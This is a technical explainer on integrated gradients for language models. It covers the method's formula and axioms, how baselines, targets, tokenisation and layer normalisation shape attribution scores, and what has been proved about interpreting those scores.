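# Integrated Gradients for Language Models: How Baselines and Tokenisation Change the Attributions

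## How integrated gradients scores the words of a text

Integrated gradients explains a single output of a neural network by giving each feature of the input a positive or negative score for its part in that output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced the method and tried it on networks that label photographs, grade eye scans, classify questions, translate sentences and screen molecules. In a text, the features are the words or pieces of words that the network receives. The result is an attribution map, in which each piece of the text is coloured by its score, usually red if it raises the output and blue if it lowers it. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) describes this colour convention.

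The question sorter, which predicted whether a question seeks a number, a date, a string, or yes or no, shows what people hope to get from such a map. The phrase "how many" scored highly for the answer type "number", which matches the rule a person would write by hand. But the name "charles" scored highly for "yes or no", which Sundararajan and colleagues read as an undesirable correlation that the network had picked up from its training data.

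Each score is relative to a baseline, a reference input that stands for missing information. Each score also applies to one of the pieces that software splits the text into before the network receives it. Changing the baseline or how the text is split can highlight different words, even though the network and the sentence are the same.

### What the model receives and returns

Before a language model processes a text, a program called the tokeniser cuts it into tokens, each of which is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. "The movie was good!" might become five tokens, and a rarer word such as "unwatchable" might become three on its own. The model then replaces each token with its embedding, a row of d numbers from a table that has one row for every token in the model's vocabulary. A text of n tokens therefore enters the model as a grid of n × d numbers.

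The model produces logits, which are raw scores for the possible outputs. A generative model computes one logit for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). A classifier computes one logit per class instead. An attribution method explains one number at a time, called the target, which the user has to choose. The target could be the logit of the class "positive" or the probability of one particular next token.

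### Why the slope at the input can mislead

Integrated gradients starts from the gradient. For each number in the grid, the gradient gives the rate at which the target changes when that number moves slightly and all the others stay fixed. A word such as "good" can't be changed slightly, but its embedding can, so the computation runs on embeddings.

A steep slope means that the target is sensitive to a feature, which is different from how much the feature contributes. Ancona and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments: C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂. The gradient is 1.05 for the first investment and 10 for the second, regardless of the amounts invested. If the investor puts 1,000 into the first and 10 into the second, the first contributes 1,050 to the final capital and the second contributes 100. Each contribution is the gradient multiplied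 by the amount invested.

The gradient times input method does the same for a network. It multiplies each number in a token's embedding by the gradient with respect to that number, then adds up the products to get one score per token.

This works for a straight-line relation and can fail for a bent one. Sundararajan and colleagues give a network with a single input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks, returns its argument if that is positive and zero otherwise. The function f therefore rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1 for larger x. If the baseline is 0 and the input is 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, and all of that change must be due to x because nothing else changed. But f is flat at x = 2, so the gradient there is 0, and gradient times input gives 0 × 2 = 0.

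Such flattening, or saturation, also occurs in large networks. A tutorial for the machine-learning library TensorFlow brightens a photograph of a fireboat step by step from black to normal exposure and records the probability that an image classifier gives to "fireboat". The probability largely levels off at about 0.4 over the last 40 per cent of the brightening, so slopes measured at normal exposure miss most of the rise.

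### The formula, and what the scores add up to

Integrated gradients collects slopes all the way from the baseline to the input. Write F for the function that leads from the input to the target, x for the input and x′ for the baseline. The score of feature i is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_{0}^{1} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The number α marks a position on the straight line from the baseline (α = 0) to the real input (α = 1), and at points in between the model receives a blend of the two. The integral is the average slope for feature i along this line, and the factor in front is the feature's change from baseline to input. Gradient times input is the same formula with a zero baseline and the slope at the real input in place of the average slope.

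In the one-variable example, the line runs from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so the average slope is ½ and the score is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the full increase in the output.

Nobody solves this integral exactly for a real network. A sum over m evenly spaced points replaces it:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

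With m = 5, the points in the example are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. Only the first two lie on the slope, so the sum is 2 × 2/5 = 0.8. With 25 points, it is 0.96. For this function, Potts's Stanford lecture slides, *Analysis methods in NLP*, give 0 for gradient times input and about 1 for integrated gradients.

That the exact score equals the rise of the output is no accident of the example. Sundararajan and colleagues call the general property completeness:

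$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

The proof uses the fundamental theorem of calculus. As α grows, F changes at a rate equal to the sum, over all features, of each feature's slope times its total change from baseline to input. Integrating this rate from α = 0 to α = 1 gives the total change in F. Integrating each feature's term separately gives that feature's score, so the scores add up to the total change in F. The proof requires F to be smooth except at points such as isolated kinks, and common networks meet this condition.

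Because of completeness, the scores are in the same unit as the model's output and add up to the difference between its output on the text and its output on the baseline. If the logit for "positive" is 4 on a film review and 1 on the baseline, the scores of the review's tokens add up to 3. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore recommend a baseline on which the target output is close to zero, so that the scores divide up nearly the whole output and a reader can interpret them without referring to the baseline.

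Completeness is one of several axioms, or conditions that a sound method ought to meet, by which Sundararajan and colleagues justify the design. The others are:

- Sensitivity: if input and baseline differ in one feature only and the outputs differ, that feature gets a score other than zero. A second part adds the converse case, that a feature on which the function does not depend at all gets zero.
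- Implementation invariance: two networks that return the same output for every possible input get the same scores, however differently their insides work.
- Linearity: if a network's output is a weighted sum of the outputs of two other networks, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores.
- Symmetry: two features that one could swap without ever changing the output, and that have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, get equal scores.

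Gradient times input violates the first of these conditions, as the flat stretch of f shows. Sundararajan and colleagues borrow a theorem from the economics of cost sharing, which studies how to split a project's cost among its users. They interpret it to mean that the only methods that satisfy completeness, linearity, implementation invariance and the second part of sensitivity are those that add up gradients along some path from baseline to input. They then argue that the straight line is the only such path that also respects symmetry. The axioms constrain the scores mathematically but do not by themselves determine what a reader may infer from a map.

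### A sentence, step by step

For "The movie was good!" and a sentiment classifier, the computation goes as follows.

1. The tokeniser cuts the sentence into tokens, and the model looks up their embeddings, which gives a grid of five rows.
2. The user chooses a baseline grid of the same shape. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, describe the usual choice for text as the embedding of the padding token, a filler that brings short texts up to a common length. Every row of the baseline is then the same.
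3. The program computes m blends of the two grids. All the rows move together: at the midpoint, each lies halfway between padding and its own word, a place where there is normally no token at all.
4. For each blend, the program runs the model forward to the target and then backward to get the gradient at every number in the grid.
5. It averages the m gradients and multiplies each average by the difference between input and baseline at that place in the grid.
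6. It adds the results along each row. "Good" now has one score, and so has every other token.

A small invented example shows the last two steps. The text consists of "good", with the embedding (2, 1), and "film", with the embedding (1, 0). The model computes s by adding the first numbers of both embeddings and subtracting the second numbers, then returns 1 − ReLU(1 − s). For this text, s is 2 and the output is 1. For an all-zero baseline, s and the output are both 0.

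Between the baseline and the text, s rises evenly from 0 to 2, so the output responds only during the first half. The average slope is +½ for the first number in each embedding and −½ for the second. Multiplying these slopes by the differences from the baseline gives 1 and −½ for "good", and ½ and 0 for "film". Each word's two numbers add up to ½, so together the words account for the full rise of 1. Gradient times input would give each word 0.

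Each step requires one forward and one backward pass through the model, so more steps take more computation. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually approximate the integral to within 5 per cent. They advise users to check that the scores add up to approximately the difference between the two outputs, and to increase m if they do not. Their own translation network needed 100 to 1,000 steps, which they attribute to the network being highly nonlinear. According to TensorFlow's tutorial, the number can reach the thousands in practice. Sanyal and Ren also use a 5 per cent limit on the gap between the summed scores and the difference in outputs.

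The check is easy to skip. According to the *Integrated Gradients* documentation for Captum, one of the standard software implementations, the program uses 50 steps and a baseline of zeros by default, and reports the gap only on request. A small gap is evidence only that the numerical approximation is accurate, since the gap can be just as small with an odd baseline as with a sensible one.

### The choices a user makes

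To score a text, the user must settle six things: the baseline, the path, the target, the number of steps, how to reduce an embedding's scores to one number, and which unit of text receives the score. Integrated gradients is defined with a straight path, so a method that uses another path is a related method. Two people can differ on all five other choices and still both be using integrated gradients.

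Recent work uses several baselines. Sundararajan and colleagues preferred zeros for text, and *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) follows them. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses the embedding of the mask token because its model learned during training to fill in masked positions. Users also decide how much of the input the baseline replaces. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026), which studies models that take both images and text, replaces the user's words with padding and the image with a black one, but keeps the surrounding template and special tokens. The 2017 translation experiment also kept the start and end markers. A token whose embedding is the same in the baseline and the input scores exactly zero, however much the model depends on it, because the integral is multiplied by the difference between the two embeddings.

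Completeness fixes only the total of the scores, and the choice of path affects how that total is divided. Suppose a function returns the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Along the straight line, the first number is always smaller, so only it affects the output and it gets the whole score of 1. Another method from the cost-sharing literature, Shapley–Shubik, switches the features from baseline to input one at a time and averages over all orders, which gives each number ½. Sundararajan and colleagues remark that preferring one answer over the other seems somewhat subjective. For text, Sanyal and Ren propose a path that bends to stay near the embeddings of real words.

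*Real Images, Worse Judgments* uses the logit of the model's top-ranked next token as the target. The translation experiment used the probability of each output token in turn, which gives one attribution map per output token. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also allows the target to be a whole string that the user supplies and keeps the same across prompts. Logits and probabilities can give different scores because softmax makes each probability depend on every logit. For example, an input token that only lowers the logit of "negative" can get a positive score when the target is the probability of "positive", but a score of zero when the target is the logit of "positive".

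The next step reduces each token's row of values to one number. Adding the signed values preserves completeness and makes the sign meaningful. When the baseline masks the prompt, a positive score marks a token that drives the model toward the target, and a negative score marks one that suppresses the target. *Jacobian Scopes* instead takes the row's L2 norm (its length as a vector), which is never negative. An older study, *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022), computed both a norm and a mean from the same scores.

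Adding a token's signed values and taking their norm can rank words differently. In the two-word example, adding the signed values gives "good" and "film" ½ each, but the norm gives "good" about 1.12 and "film" ½, because the positive and negative parts of "good" no longer cancel. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* adds the signed values first and then reports each token's absolute score as a share of the total, so a token that raises the target by 2 gets the same score as one that lowers it by 2.

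The last choice is which unit of text to score. The model fixes the tokens, so a user who wants scores for words, phrases or longer stretches has to combine token scores. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (2026) groups the tokens of a model's written-out reasoning into segments and measures how strong each segment's attribution is and how consistently it points in one direction. Summing signed token scores within each unit preserves the total, but results based on norms or absolute values depend on where the text is divided.

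### Faithful maps and convincing maps

An attribution map can look right to a reader and still misdescribe the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects how the model reached its output.

Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a fictional system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because they would learn to distrust the model when punctuation is highlighted, even though the highlighted tokens have nothing to do with how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness, because it measures plausibility. They also object to evaluating explanations against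 human-provided correct answers, since an explanation has to work for a model's mistakes as well as its successes.

Jacovi and Goldberg suggest treating an attribution map as a claim that certain tokens matter more than others, and testing that claim on the model. Deleting the tokens with the highest scores should change the output, while deleting those with the lowest scores should hardly affect it. Such tests assume that the parts of a text contribute independently, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg report without endorsing. They also doubt that any explanation will ever be faithful in every case, because an explanation simplifies and so loses information. They think it is more useful to ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs.

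This matters most in diagnosis. TensorFlow's tutorial advises developers to compare the highlighted features with their own intuition, and to treat a mismatch as a possible sign of overfitting or of a bug in the model or data. But a mismatch might also come from the attribution method. Sundararajan and colleagues found it hard to separate a model's errors from those of an attribution method, which was one of their reasons for taking an axiomatic approach.

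Anyone reporting that the question sorter relies on the name "charles" therefore needs reason to believe that the maps are faithful for this network and this kind of question. A high score under one baseline is weak evidence if an equally defensible baseline moves the score to another word. The claim can also be tested without a map. If it is true, replacing "charles" with a different name should make the network less likely to answer "yes or no".

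## How the choice of baseline enters the scores

The baseline appears twice in the formula for integrated gradients. It sets the difference xᵢ − x′ᵢ that multiplies the average slope, and it sets where the path begins and therefore which slopes go into the average. The baseline value of one word can change the score of another because it changes the path.

### One function, four baselines

Take the function F(x₁, x₂) = x₁·x₂ at the input (2, 3), where the output is 6. The slope for x₁ is x₂, and the slope for x₂ is x₁. On a straight path, the average of each variable is the midpoint between its baseline value and its final value, so the two scores are

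$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = (x_1 - x'_1)\cdot\frac{x_2 + x'_2}{2}, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_2 = (x_2 - x'_2)\cdot\frac{x_1 + x'_1}{2}$$

From the baseline (0, 0), the first score is 2 × 1.5 = 3 and the second is 3 × 1 = 3. Other baselines give other results:

| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| (0, 2) | 0 | 5 | 1 |
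| (2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The scores add up to 6 in every row, as completeness requires, and every row follows the advice to pick a baseline with an output near zero. Yet x₁ and x₂ tie in the first row, x₂ scores higher in the second and fourth, and x₁ scores much higher in the third. Neither the advice nor the completeness check determines which ranking to report.

In the first two rows, x₂ goes from 0 to 3, but its score rises from 3 to 4.5 because x₁ now starts at 1, which makes the slope for x₂ steeper along the whole path. This happens only when features interact. In a plain sum such as 5x₁ + 4x₂, each score is the coefficient times the feature's own difference from the baseline, regardless of the other feature's value or baseline. Language models contain many products. Attention, the mechanism by which a transformer passes information between tokens, multiplies weights computed from some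 tokens by vectors computed from others. A different baseline for "not" can therefore change the score of "good".

In the last row, x₁ scores 0 because it equals its baseline value, although there would be no output without x₁. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, give a medical example in which a model has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's reading were 0 and the baseline were all zeros, blood sugar would get no importance, although that reading would be fatal. They also point out that a missing feature ought to score 0, since that is what a baseline is for. The problem arises when the value that stands for "missing" can also be informative.

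Sundararajan and colleagues ask that a baseline convey "a complete absence of signal" as well as give a near-zero output. They add this second condition because an attacker can imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope so that a network's output for "elephant" is zero. If the altered photograph were used as the baseline for "elephant", the scores would partly reflect the microscope and the tampering. The researchers accept both a black image and one of random noise as signal-free baselines for photographs, so the second condition too leaves room for choice.

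### Zero depends on where the scale starts

The meaning of an all-zero baseline depends on how the model's inputs are recorded, even though zero seems the obvious way to represent nothing. Suppose a second model receives z₁ = x₁ − 1 in place of x₁ and computes (z₁ + 1)·x₂, so its output always matches the first model's. The input (2, 3) becomes (1, 3), and the zero baseline now gives scores of 1.5 and 4.5, compared with 3 and 3 for the first model. The scores differ because the second model's zero baseline corresponds to (1, 0) in the first model's inputs.

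*Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (2022) credits Kindermans and colleagues with finding that zeros and some other fixed baselines fail a test in which a linear change to the inputs should leave the explanation unchanged. *Interpretability*, a blog post on attributing one layer's activations to another's, describes choosing a baseline as choosing a coordinate origin.

The same shift is possible inside a text classifier. A classifier built on BERT, for example, adds a position embedding to each token's embedding. If we add a fixed vector to every token embedding and subtract it from every position embedding, each sum stays the same, and so does the classifier's output for any text. But the token embeddings have moved relative to the zero vector, so scores from a zero baseline on the token embeddings change. The padding embedding, the mask embedding and the average embedding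 all move with the other token embeddings, so scores from those baselines stay the same. This is an advantage over zero, though it doesn't make padding or a mask any better at representing absence.

### The usual baselines for text

Each baseline used for text compares the words with something different. Most of these baselines are also off-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the model's training data, so the model's output on them may be close to arbitrary.

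| Baseline | Question that the scores address | Is the baseline off-distribution? |
|---|---|---|
| Zero vector | What do the words add to an input of all zeros? | Yes, unless some token happens to have a zero embedding |
| Padding token | What do the words add to filler of the same length? | Usually, because models learn to skip padding |
| Mask token | What do the words add if only the length of the text is known? | Usually, because training hides only some of a text |
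| Unknown token | What does it add to recognise the words? | Usually, because texts made only of unrecognised words are rare |
| Average embedding | How do these words differ from the average word? | Yes, because the average is normally no token's embedding |
| Many real texts, with the scores averaged | How does this text differ from the sampled texts? | No, though the blends along each path are |

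Sundararajan and colleagues (2017) argue for an all-zero embedding as the baseline. They observe that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings with small norms, so in the limit an entirely unimportant word would have an embedding of zero. They concede that the all-zero vector, unlike a black image, is not a valid input. Their argument assumes that an embedding's norm reflects the word's importance and that the model uses that norm. Some transformers discard the norm at the first step, with consequences discussed later.

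The padding embedding is a practical baseline because it is an actual row of the embedding table. However, software normally masks padded positions so that the model ignores them. This mask has to be removed during attribution, because otherwise the words blended into those positions would have no effect. The model then has to process vectors that it had little or no training to interpret. The padding embedding may never have been trained either, in which case it keeps its initial value. If that value was zero, the pad baseline is the same as the zero baseline.

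The mask token probably best represents an unknown word, since models such as BERT learn to fill it in. But BERT's training masks only a small share of the tokens in each text and leaves the rest as context. A fully masked text has no context, so the model's output for it has to be measured. Most models that generate text from left to right have no mask token.

An unknown token made more sense as a baseline when vocabularies consisted of whole words. It replaced every word outside the vocabulary, largely names, misspellings and rare terms, so its embedding came to represent a rare word more than a missing one. The presence of a rare word can itself be evidence. A spam filter, for example, might well learn that unrecognised words suggest spam. Tokenisers that build rare words from smaller pieces seldom produce the unknown token, so its embedding gets little training.

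Using the average embedding as the baseline avoids picking a particular token, but the average can be computed in different ways. A plain mean over the vocabulary gives a rare word fragment the same weight as "the", while a mean weighted by frequency moves towards common words and punctuation. A fixed baseline also gives a score of zero to any word whose embedding equals it. The average has a milder form of this problem, because the method multiplies the gradients by the difference between the word's embedding and the baseline, so a word near the average can get a low score even if it affects the prediction.

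Averaging the scores over many baselines is different from averaging the baselines themselves. In the product example, the scores from (1, 0) and (0, 2) average to 3.25 and 2.75, while using the midpoint of those baselines, (0.5, 1), as a single baseline gives 3 and 2.5. Sturmfels and colleagues describe expected gradients, a method that draws real examples from the training data as baselines and averages the scores over them. The scores then add up to the output minus the average output on the sampled examples. A feature might match its baseline value in one sample, and so score zero there, but it is unlikely to match in all of them. The method needs more computation, because the sum converges more slowly when it has to cover many paths as well as many points on each.

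When the baseline is another review, integrated gradients compares the fourth word of one review with whatever word comes fourth in the other, and the two reviews may differ in length. The path between them is still unrealistic, even though both ends are real texts, because the blends along it don't match any words.

### "Neutral" has several meanings with two classes

The advice to choose a baseline with a near-zero output suits a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. An uninformative image might get a probability of about 0.001 for each class, which is both close to zero and neutral.

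With two classes, the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" add up to 1, so a baseline with almost no probability for "positive" is not neutral, because the model classifies it as negative with near certainty. A probability of 0.5 would be neutral in the sense of favouring neither class. A third candidate is the base rate. If 80 per cent of the training reviews were positive, a well-calibrated model that has learned nothing about a review should return 0.8.

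If the model gives a review a probability of 0.95 for "positive", the scores of its words add up to 0.93 when the baseline's output is 0.02, 0.45 when it is 0.5, and 0.15 when it is 0.8. The total can also be negative. If the model gives a clearly negative review a probability of 0.9 for "negative" and gives the baseline 0.98 for the same class, the scores add up to −0.08. The map then shows the words of a negative review lowering, on balance, the probability that it is negative. This is correct relative to the baseline but very misleading to a reader who doesn't know the baseline's output.

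The ambiguity remains with logits. Adding the same constant to both logits leaves both probabilities unchanged, so a single logit of zero has no fixed meaning. A difference of zero between the two logits always corresponds to even odds, but the base rate of 80 per cent corresponds to a difference of about 1.39. The user must still choose between even odds and the base rate.

It may be better to choose a baseline that contrasts with the input than to look for a neutral one. Bardhan, Neeraj and colleagues (2024) do this in *Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients*, for a small network that separates simulated collisions containing a hypothetical heavy particle from ordinary background collisions. They object to a zero baseline because some measurements can never be 0, and for an angle between −π and π, a value of 0 describes a particular direction. They instead average the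 scores over about 200 background events used as baselines, drawn equally from ten kinds of process, so that the scores describe what sets a collision apart from the background. For a positive review, the equivalent baseline would be a sample of negative reviews.

Bardhan and colleagues compared the baselines by retraining the network on only the top-ranked features. Features chosen with averaged background baselines gave higher accuracy than those chosen with zeros until about 15 features were in use. This is evidence that the features chosen with background baselines were informative, but weaker evidence that the original network relied on them, because a retrained network can use features that the original ignored. They also tested removing features and found no clear pattern, which they attributed to overlapping information among the features.

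### When normalisation discards the length of the vector

Many transformers apply layer normalisation to each token's vector. This step subtracts the mean μ of the vector's numbers from each of them and divides by their standard deviation σ:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x)_i = \frac{x_i - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \varepsilon}}$$

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. A learned rescaling and shift usually follow, but they don't affect the argument. Doubling a vector doubles both the top and the bottom of the fraction, so the vector's length doesn't affect the result unless it is so short that ε matters.

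If the path scales each token's whole input vector up from zero, and the model passes that vector only to an initial layer normalisation, then F(αx) = F(x) at every point of the path except very close to the baseline, where the output jumps from F(0) to F(x).

The slopes follow from this. Differentiating both sides of F(αx) = F(x) with respect to xᵢ shows that the slope at αx is 1/α times the slope at x. In the m-step sum, α takes the values k/m, so

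$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx x_i\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{m}{k}\,\frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i} = \Big(1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1m\Big)\; x_i\,\frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

This is gradient times input multiplied by the same number for every feature (about 4.5 for 50 steps and 6.3 for 300), so the extra computation changes only the scale of the map.

The score of each token is also 0. Layer normalisation is applied to each token separately, so scaling one token's vector alone does not change the output. The derivative of the output with respect to this scaling is therefore 0. That derivative is the sum of the vector's entries, each multiplied by its gradient, which is the token's gradient times input score. Multiplying the score by 4.5 still gives 0. The scores of all the tokens add up to roughly 0, whereas completeness requires them to add up to F(x) − F(0).

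As a two-variable example, let F = x₁/√(x₁² + x₂²), which also ignores the length of its input, and set F(0, 0) = 0. At (3, 4) the output is 0.6. Gradient times input gives 0.384 for x₁ and −0.384 for x₂. The m-step scores are ±0.88 with 5 steps, ±1.73 with 50 and ±2.61 with 500. More steps make the individual scores larger, but their sum stays at 0 rather than approaching 0.6.

Under layer normalisation, the sum would recover only once some of its points were close enough to zero for ε to matter, which happens at values of α around √ε/σ. With ε = 10⁻¹² and σ = 0.05, that is about 0.00002, so placing even one point there would take about 50,000 steps.

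The failure looks different depending on how the user turns each row of values into one number. Adding the signed values leaves residues from ε and rounding, which a program can turn into a vivid map if it stretches its colour scale to fit the largest score. Taking the norm of each row instead gives sizeable scores, but they rank the words exactly as the norm of gradient times input would. Running the completeness check exposes the problem in both cases.

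*LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) proves that, for layer normalisation on its own, integrated gradients from a zero baseline with any fixed number of steps tends to 0 as ε tends to 0. The factor 1 + ½ + … + 1/m comes from the rule for the slopes above, not from that proof.

In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) had already derived that only a share ε/(ε + σ²) of the total gradient times input score remains after passing back through the layer. With the values just given, that is less than a billionth. They call this a "relevance collapse". *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) explains the mechanism inside transformers, where each vector is a sum of contributions from earlier components. If one contribution shrinks, the divisor shrinks too and the layer amplifies the others. Ordinary gradients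 include this compensation and so understate what a component contributes.

All three works propose a similar remedy, which is to treat the divisor as a constant when computing gradients. The result is no longer the gradient of the function the model computes, and it can depend on how the network is coded. Sundararajan and colleagues introduced implementation invariance to rule out this dependence.

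Another way to avoid the problem is to start the path just after the division by σ, with zero vectors there. The exact integral is still correct with layer normalisation, because it includes the short stretch next to the baseline where the normalised vectors grow from zero to full length. If all the tokens have the same σ, the normalised vectors follow a straight line over that stretch, so a path started after the division gives the same token scores with an ordinary number of steps. If σ varies, the two paths differ somewhat. It is a separate question whether a zero vector means anything at that point in the model.

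The derivation assumes that the vector being normalised keeps its direction along the path. BERT adds token, position and segment embeddings and then normalises the sum, so the derivation applies when a user scales the whole sum. BERT results from experiments with known important words match it. If the user scales only the token embedding, the position and segment embeddings stay fixed, so the vector changes direction along the path and the output can change too. A pad or mask baseline has the same effect, because the path no longer runs straight out from zero.

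The third exception covers many current generative models. They normalise a copy of the vector before each block of layers, then add the block's output to the unnormalised original and pass the sum on. The original vector's length therefore matters, because it determines how much the original counts relative to what the blocks add.

Mehri and colleagues also measured the gap between the summed scores and the change in output, on 100 photographs and seven vision transformers. The average gap was 6.2 logits for integrated gradients with 50 steps and a zero baseline, and 8.3 for gradient times input. This confirms that 50 steps can be far too few for a transformer. The experiment doesn't test the full collapse, because a standard vision transformer adds position embeddings before its first normalisation, so dimming the pixels doesn't just shorten the vectors.

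### Evidence from image classifiers

Researchers have compared baselines most directly on images, where the effects are visible. Sturmfels and colleagues tested them on Inception V4, an image classifier. With a black baseline, the attribution map for "killer whale" left out the black parts of the whale. A baseline of any other single colour likewise left out the parts of an image that matched that colour.

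Their alternative baselines also had defects. The image farthest from the original in pixel values avoids the blindness to pixels that match the baseline, but it carries much information about the original and so represents absence poorly. A blurred copy favours edges and fine texture, because blurring hardly changes pixels that resemble their neighbours. Random noise matches some pixels by chance, which the user can correct for by averaging over many draws.

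Sturmfels and colleagues then removed the highest-scored pixels from 1,000 images and tracked the output for the correct class. Baselines drawn from the training data or from uniform noise did well. The blurred baseline did equally well when they removed pixels by blurring them. Such a test may therefore favour whichever baseline represents missing pixels the same way the test does. They did not name a best baseline.

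*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent measurements of this sensitivity, using attribution maps for 500 photographs and the classifier ResNet18. The model's confidence is recorded as pixels are added to an image in order of attribution score, and again as they are removed in the same order. The map's score is the difference between the two records, and higher is better. Ordinary integrated gradients scored 0.156 with a black image as the baseline, 0.272 with an image of average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy.

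Changing the baseline thus nearly doubled the result. In Kim and colleagues' main comparison on the same classifier, switching from gradient times input to integrated gradients with a black baseline raised the measure only from 0.104 to 0.159. On this evidence, the choice of baseline mattered more than the choice between the two methods.

The ranking of the baselines was different for other paths, though, even with the same photographs and classifier. Guided integrated gradients, which changes the least sensitive pixels first, did best with the average colour. The path that Kim and colleagues propose, which brings in large structures before fine detail, did best with the black image (0.345) and worst with the blurred copy (0.314).

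## What has been proved about reading attribution scores

Integrated gradients can give the same attribution map to models that follow different rules. For example, let x₁ and x₂ stand for two words, each equal to 1 if its word is in the text and 0 if not. The product x₁·x₂ is 1 only when both words are present, the average (x₁ + x₂)/2 adds 1/2 for each word present, and x₁ + x₂ − x₁·x₂ is 1 when at least one word is present.

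All three functions rise from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1 at the input (1, 1). On the straight path between these points, both variables equal α, so the slope for x₁ is α for the product, ½ for the average and 1 − α for the either-or function. Each of these slopes averages ½ over the path, and the same holds for x₂.

| Function | Scores of x₁ and x₂ | Output when x₁ is set to 0 | Fall in output |
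|---|---|---|---|
| x₁·x₂ (both needed) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 (each counts half) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ + x₂ − x₁·x₂ (either is enough) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

These scores are exact, so more integration steps would not distinguish the functions. The attribution map doesn't show how the words interact or what rule combines them. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged in their conclusion that they had not addressed interactions between features or the logic the network uses.

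The three functions belong to a larger family. For any number c, the function

$$F_c(x_1, x_2) = \frac{x_1 + x_2}{2} + c\,\Big(x_1 x_2 - \frac{x_1 + x_2}{2}\Big)$$

also gives scores of 0.5 and 0.5, while setting x₁ to 0 lowers the output by (1 + c)/2. The values 1, 0 and −1 for c give back the functions in the table. With c = −3, setting x₁ to 0 raises the output from 1 to 2, although x₁ has a positive score. The map is therefore compatible with any effect of deleting the word.

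### How far the axioms single out the method

Sundararajan and colleagues argued that the axioms require a path method and that symmetry requires the path to be straight. Later papers found gaps in both steps, so the argument does not rule out other methods whose attributions are equally acceptable.

The cost-sharing theorem behind the path claim assumes that serving more demand never makes a project cheaper and that nobody's share is negative. Neither assumption has to hold for a network, because its output can go down as well as up and its attribution scores can be negative. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) shows that the claim is false for networks if it is read as covering paths on which no feature reverses direction, and averages over such paths.

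A path that doubles back shows the problem. Suppose the function is the product x₁·x₂, and the path starts at (0, 0), goes once around the unit square through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1), and then goes from (0, 0) through (1, 0) to (1, 1). Integrating the gradients along this path gives −1 for x₁ and 2 for x₂. The scores add up to 1, which is the change in the product, and the method also satisfies the other axioms in the claim. Yet x₁ gets a negative score, even though raising x₁ never lowers the product on the square.

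Lundstrom and colleagues exclude paths that turn back by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. It requires that no feature get a negative score if the output never falls as features move from baseline to input. They prove that, for smooth functions, a method satisfies this axiom together with completeness, linearity and a zero score for unused features exactly when it is an average over paths that never turn back. Under some technical conditions, the result extends to networks that contain ReLU. Infinitely many methods still satisfy all four axioms.

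Symmetry rules out fewer path methods than the 2017 paper claimed. It applies only to two features that have equal values in the baseline and equal values in the input. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, construct a path that is straight in that case and curved otherwise, so it satisfies symmetry without being integrated gradients. They call the construction artificial and see no reason to prefer it. For text, however, the symmetry condition almost never applies, because two numbers in the embeddings will seldom match in both the input and the baseline.

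*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) proves that, among methods that use a single path that never turns back, only integrated gradients satisfies both symmetry and affine scale invariance. Affine scale invariance means, for example, that if a model takes a temperature in Fahrenheit, converting the input, the baseline and the model to Celsius must leave the scores unchanged. The axiom doesn't justify a zero baseline, because it requires the user to convert the baseline along with the input and the model.

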